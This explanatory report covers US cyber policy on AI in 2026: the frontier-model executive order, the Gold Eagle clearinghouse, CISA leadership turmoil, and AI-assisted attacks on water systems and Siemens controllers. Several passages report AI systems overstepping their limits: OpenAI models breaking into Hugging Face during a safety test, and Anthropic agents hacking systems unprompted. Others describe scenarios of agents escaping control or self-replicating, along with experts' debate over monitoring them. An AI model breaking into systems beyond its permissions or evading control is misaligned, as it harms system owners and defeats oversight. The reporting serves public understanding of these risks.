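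Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* gave the period as up to 30 days before public release, which may come much later, since Anthropic's partners were using Mythos while the public could not. The order also rules out using these provisions to require licences for new models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

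Accounts differ on how much Trump had weakened the order. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* called the signed version "narrowed" and reported that the cancelled version had stricter requirements. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had got the window shortened to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Sacks may have secured his changes before that draft leaked, or Axios's sources may have exaggerated them.

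The order gave CISA a larger role than the May story had suggested. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal networks, one of the few areas where it has that power. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Weeks earlier, CISA had lacked access to such a model. CAISI, which did have access, got no role in the order. When Axios asked about the order, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

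The order put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. This closely matched what Axios had reported from the draft. The clearinghouse was clearly needed, because finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Sabin's 2 June newsletter reported that about 50 organisations using Mythos had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

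The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the administration said it had already begun to receive information. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that nobody had said which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

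CISA answered part of that a month later. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, described Gold Eagle as a tool that takes in reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and helps check whether the flaws are real. A report that qualifies then opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to tell software makers about flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon were managing Gold Eagle together by September, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley Rein. The Treasury was formally in charge, but much of the practical work went through CISA's system. The "back seat" description may have been accurate in May, but by August it no longer fitted this part of the government's response.

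It is less clear whether Gold Eagle will make much difference. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. Like the JCDC, it relies on companies volunteering information that may embarrass them. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, warned in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had been told little about their legal protection. The 2015 law that might cover them was due to expire again on 30 September. But the water industry had decided to take part through its information-sharing centre, WaterISAC.

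### The changes of November 2026

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was the next to leave. *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) broke the news in Axios on 19 November. Two sources told Axios that he did not want to serve another two years, that he was leaving in time for Republicans to confirm a successor, and that the departure was amicable. But *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cited reports that Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had pushed for the departure because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Both accounts could be true, since officials who lose an internal dispute often leave on good terms.

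Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. At first she was to serve as acting director, but Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that the acting job went instead to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had also made AI czar. A White House official said strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump to nominate her for the permanent post. She would advise Clayton until the Senate voted. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported the arrangement in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

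On 24 November, Sabin (2026) wrote in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that Cairncross was "out", but gave no reason. A former CISA official told her that recent technology outages had shown how badly the administration communicated about cybersecurity, and that the change could give Clayton more influence. A former senior cyber official said the country had "no cyber leadership team in place".

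That is an exaggeration, as is the "leadership vacuum" in one of the story's headlines. Clayton was running the White House office, and Andersen had been running CISA since February. A better criticism is that both were serving temporarily and Clayton already had two other large jobs. A senior administration official replied that Clayton meant to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies and that his other duties overlapped with cybersecurity. Huston said Trump had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority".

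Mike LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA and chief information security officer at the data company Palantir, was in more trouble. When he appeared before the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told him she feared a "cyber 9/11" and asked whether he supported cutting 1,000 people and $385 million from CISA. Gooding (2026) reported in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* that he said he couldn't comment on the agency's current state because he came from the private sector. Matishak (2026) reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* that he promised to return with a "gap analysis". The size of the cuts was public, though an outsider could reasonably want to look at the agency before committing himself.

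LoSapio also denied that the events of 6 January 2021 at the Capitol were an attack, and he would not say who had won the popular vote in 2020, according to Scripps News' *Trump nominee to lead election security agency* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026) that two senators, the Democrat Wyden and the Republican Thom Tillis, then planned to place holds on his nomination. Two days before the hearing, DiMolfetta had reported in *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee* (2026) that some people in the industry had doubts about his plans for CISA and whether he would keep Andersen.

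Sabin mentioned the "bipartisan opposition" and linked to the report on the holds, but left out the remarks about 6 January that had provoked the holds. She reported that Blumenthal thought LoSapio lacked independence and that Slotkin thought he had failed to make the case for more resources. Both criticisms are easier to dismiss as party politics without the Republican's objection. A CISA spokesperson told Sabin that LoSapio had the "technical expertise, leadership, and real-world experience" for the job.

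Her most encouraging figures came from Andersen, who had told CyberScoop that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that CISA planned at least 600 more hires. If all of them joined and nobody else left, CISA would roughly replace the 1,000 people in Slotkin's count. New employees would still need time to build the contacts their predecessors had with utilities and technology companies. LoSapio also had little time to win over the Senate, because Democrats would take control of it in January.

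## What have officials warned about AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and what has happened?

On 31 May 2023, five months before Biden signed his order on AI, CISA director Jen Easterly called AI and China "the two epoch defining challenges of our time" at an Axios event. Her specific prediction about infrastructure concerned China, according to Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says*. Citing the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, she said that a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan would probably bring cyberattacks inside the United States. The attacks would be meant to delay the military and cause panic, and they could disrupt transport, oil and pipelines.

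She was less specific about AI. She said adversaries would use it to spread disinformation and to "create cyberattacks and all kinds of weapons", but she didn't explain how it would help them shut down a pipeline. She was also responding to a statement from the day before, in which more than 350 people, many from the industry, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She asked AI companies to regulate themselves while the government worked on rules.

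She made a more definite prediction in a May 2024 interview at the RSA Conference, telling Axios that AI would make "people who are less sophisticated actually better" at doing harm (*AI makes it easier for anyone to become a cybercriminal*). She still described the danger to infrastructure as Chinese hackers "burrowing into" it. She thought the best defence, with or without AI, was probably to install fixes and use secure passwords, and that AI might help protect old systems that were hard to replace.

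### "The big one"

For her Axios newsletter of 24 February 2026, Sabin asked seven former officials and security experts what the first major AI-enabled attack, or "the big one", would look like. Sabin herself thought AI could turn "manageable intrusions into large-scale crises" just by speeding up the tools hackers already had.

Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, made the most extreme prediction, comparing a possible attack to "several nuclear bombs". He feared that AI would let an enemy disable backup systems along with the main ones. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected a narrower attack, because an attacker would waste its best weapons by using them on everything. He thought utilities were the most likely target. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was most worried about hospitals. Easterly, by then out of government, expected a "quiet evolution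 of familiar tactics", in which attackers feed false data to automated systems until those systems cause the damage.

General Paul Nakasone, the former NSA head who had set up its AI Security Center, warned of an accidental attack. He thought hostile governments understood the risks of attacking the United States directly, but a non-state group without the best models might "lose control of their agents", which would then attack a poorly protected sector such as water or food. If he is right, the threat of retaliation is of limited use, because it can't deter people from an attack they don't intend. He did not explain how the agents would go from their original task to attacking one of these sectors.

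Sabin wrote that the experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack, but the answers she printed don't really support this. Only Nakasone clearly described an accident, although Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director, came close when he worried that AI would make leaders overconfident about pushing "the Big Red Button". The others may have said more about accidents in parts of the interviews she left out. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack on a new scale was coming, in "one year, five years".

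### Why small water systems are exposed

Nakasone and Mandia both mentioned water. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and publicly funded, according to a CyberScoop commentary from August 2026. Security ranks far below their operators' main job of keeping the water safe and flowing. Many systems have only a handful of employees, as Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) noted, and security spending competes with replacing old pipes and pumps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Axios it had found vulnerabilities at 277 water systems the previous year.

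The equipment at risk is usually the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves and treatment processes. Many are at least ten years old. Some utilities connect a controller directly to a cellular modem, which is convenient for distant pumps but can expose the controller to anyone on the internet. Sabin recalled in her Axios newsletter of 12 August 2025 that Iranian hackers had once got into a local water system using the default password, "1111".

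Fixing a controller is also harder than updating an office computer. The utility may have to stop the process or run it by hand during the update, and a faulty update could prolong the outage. Federal advice is to test each update away from the working plant first, but that takes equipment and time that a very small utility may not have.

Most of the rules are voluntary. Under Biden the EPA tried to require basic security measures, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Sabin's August 2025 newsletter described a smaller effort, DEF CON Franklin, which sends volunteer hackers to help water systems. After a year it had reached towns in four states.

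### How Sabin's assessment changed

The same newsletter led with two competing forecasts. In one, defenders still had the advantage, because criminals lacked money and computing power and the models were not very good at attacking. In the other, criminals were already using open-source models to look for weak systems and write malware, and would soon get much better at it. Sabin thought the two camps mainly disagreed about how far the tools would advance over the next year. She did not choose between them, writing that a company that underestimated the danger might be among the first victims, while one that overestimated it could waste millions preparing for the wrong thing.

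Six weeks later she came closer to taking a side, arguing in her Axios newsletter of 23 September 2025 that ordinary security practice still applied and that attackers were mostly using AI for familiar tasks such as writing phishing emails. Her examples were good but concerned a different problem. In one, researchers got into McDonald's AI hiring chatbot because its administrator's password was "123456". That shows a company failing to protect an AI product, but it is poor evidence of what a hacker with a better model could do. She added that nobody knew what the tools would be able to do in a year.

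By 14 July 2026, Sabin was reporting in her Axios newsletter that the barriers to AI-assisted crime were "starting to fall". Models that anyone could download were catching up with the leading companies' models at hacking, and underground markets were selling versions without safeguards. The security firm Sysdig told her about a case it called JadePuffer, in which one person used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack. A Sysdig specialist thought somebody with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could do the same, almost exactly as Easterly predicted in 2024.

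But the JadePuffer attack was also clumsy. An analyst at another firm, Expel, told Sabin that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attacker had encrypted the data in a way that left the victim unable to recover it. A victim has little reason to pay for data it can't get back, and any payment might not have reached the attacker. The case shows that AI can do much of the work of an attack, but it does not yet show that AI can make a beginner effective at extortion.

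In her Axios newsletter of 28 July 2026, Sabin reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. She warned policymakers that utilities, hospitals and banks would be in greater danger as such models spread if the government ignored the incident. She noted that defenders already had many of the tools they needed, such as limits on what an AI agent can reach and logs of what it does. Small utilities are the least likely to have these limits or logs.

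### More flaws, but only slightly more exploitation

Warnings about AI and hacking often don't distinguish between finding a flaw, exploiting it and causing physical damage. A hacker who finds a flaw in a controller still has to reach the device, get the attack to work and know enough about the plant to disrupt it.

AI has increased the number of flaws that people find. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A separate count, which was slightly lower for 2026, put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. As late as July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of about 66,000 for the year, already 46% above the original forecast. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI, though APNIC also mentioned changes in how people report flaws.

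Exploitation has grown much less than the number of newly recorded flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 495 flaws in the first half of the year that attackers were newly known to have exploited. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly recorded flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of newly known exploited flaws to newly recorded ones fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

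This ratio compares flaws first exploited in a given period, some of them years old, with flaws published in that period. A surge in minor new flaws therefore lowers it even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication is more informative, and it was roughly 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. But the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which increases the risk to a utility that updates its equipment once a year.

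Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. He concluded that the danger had been overhyped but acknowledged that exploitation might still catch up. The low rate shows that flaws found by AI are not unusually dangerous once they are public, but it excludes any flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret, which would worry defenders most. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), however, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Both companies sell security products.

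At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos had taken only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems", citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

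Warner was repeating what he had heard from Rudd, and the official was anonymous, so it remains unclear how far the model got. Constantin (2026) stressed in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that this was a test and not a break-in by outsiders. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that month that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the administration to lift its restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right that other models could do similar work, restricting Mythos would not protect anyone for long.

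### The water attacks of July 2026

In late July, hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that an operator in the small town of Braham arrived on a Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Lyngaas (2026) described a coordinated attack across several states in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation. CISA later said that hackers had targeted over 100 water utilities in at least 12 states that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*.

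CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, listed lost pressure and flooding at some facilities, but said officials had no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. The design of water systems helped limit the effects, because they have much more reserve supply than power grids. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* explained that staff at one plant restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, and that residents noticed nothing because the water tower usually holds enough for two days.

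The National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* said that federal investigators had not yet attributed the attacks to anyone, though the attacks coincided with a rise in Iranian-linked hacking of industrial controllers.

The best evidence that hackers are using AI against infrastructure came on 19 August, in an advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, in sectors including energy, water and food. They called this "an active threat" and said AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise such attacks require. They thought the hackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. The advisory names no attacker and reports no disruption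 from the scripts. Siemens told Smart Industry that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities in the controllers (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*).

Five federal agencies have confirmed AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers, and officials in several states have confirmed physical disruption at waterworks. Neither the advisory nor the accounts of the July attacks show that AI caused the disruption.

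In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, published six days after the advisory, Sabin (2026) wrote that the scripts targeted a type of device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. This is true of programmable logic controllers in general, but the advisory covers only Siemens models and doesn't mention Minnesota. Readers could easily conclude that AI had stopped the pumps. Sabin also cited a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, and an expert at the security firm Nozomi Networks who had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American attacks. She gave no evidence that those hackers used AI in Britain.

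Her story is more careful than its headline. She wrote that AI "isn't fundamentally changing" how hackers get into these systems, but that it reduces the time and knowledge they need. An attacker who might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals can now ask a model. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop ways to attack controllers that water utilities use. Sabin wrote in her "Yes, but" section that the recent attacks appeared to have caused only limited disruption.

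### Old weaknesses and runaway agents

Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, took a similar view at a conference on 10 September. He said AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but had "dragged to the surface" decades-old weaknesses. Starks (2026) reported in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* that Cairncross blamed a long failure to fund and prioritise basic security. A senior FBI official said much the same that week.

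The water attacks support his point, because connecting a controller to the open internet was a bad idea long before AI chatbots existed. But his complaint about funding is less persuasive coming from an administration that cut a third of CISA's staff. He also said that governments were "buying time" and would struggle to recover if they fell behind. This suggests that the old weaknesses are more urgent than they were when a town could leave a controller exposed for years because few people knew how to attack it.

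Cairncross's account doesn't fit AI agents that break into systems without anyone telling them to. Anthropic had disclosed its fourth such incident that same week. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reported that several experts told CyberScoop that companies could control this danger too. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said that companies could monitor their agents and restrict what they are allowed to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would spread or survive.

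Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "a zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. That is a strong objection to the idea of a frontier model escaping, but it has less force against Nakasone's scenario, in which the attackers run a weaker model on their own computers.
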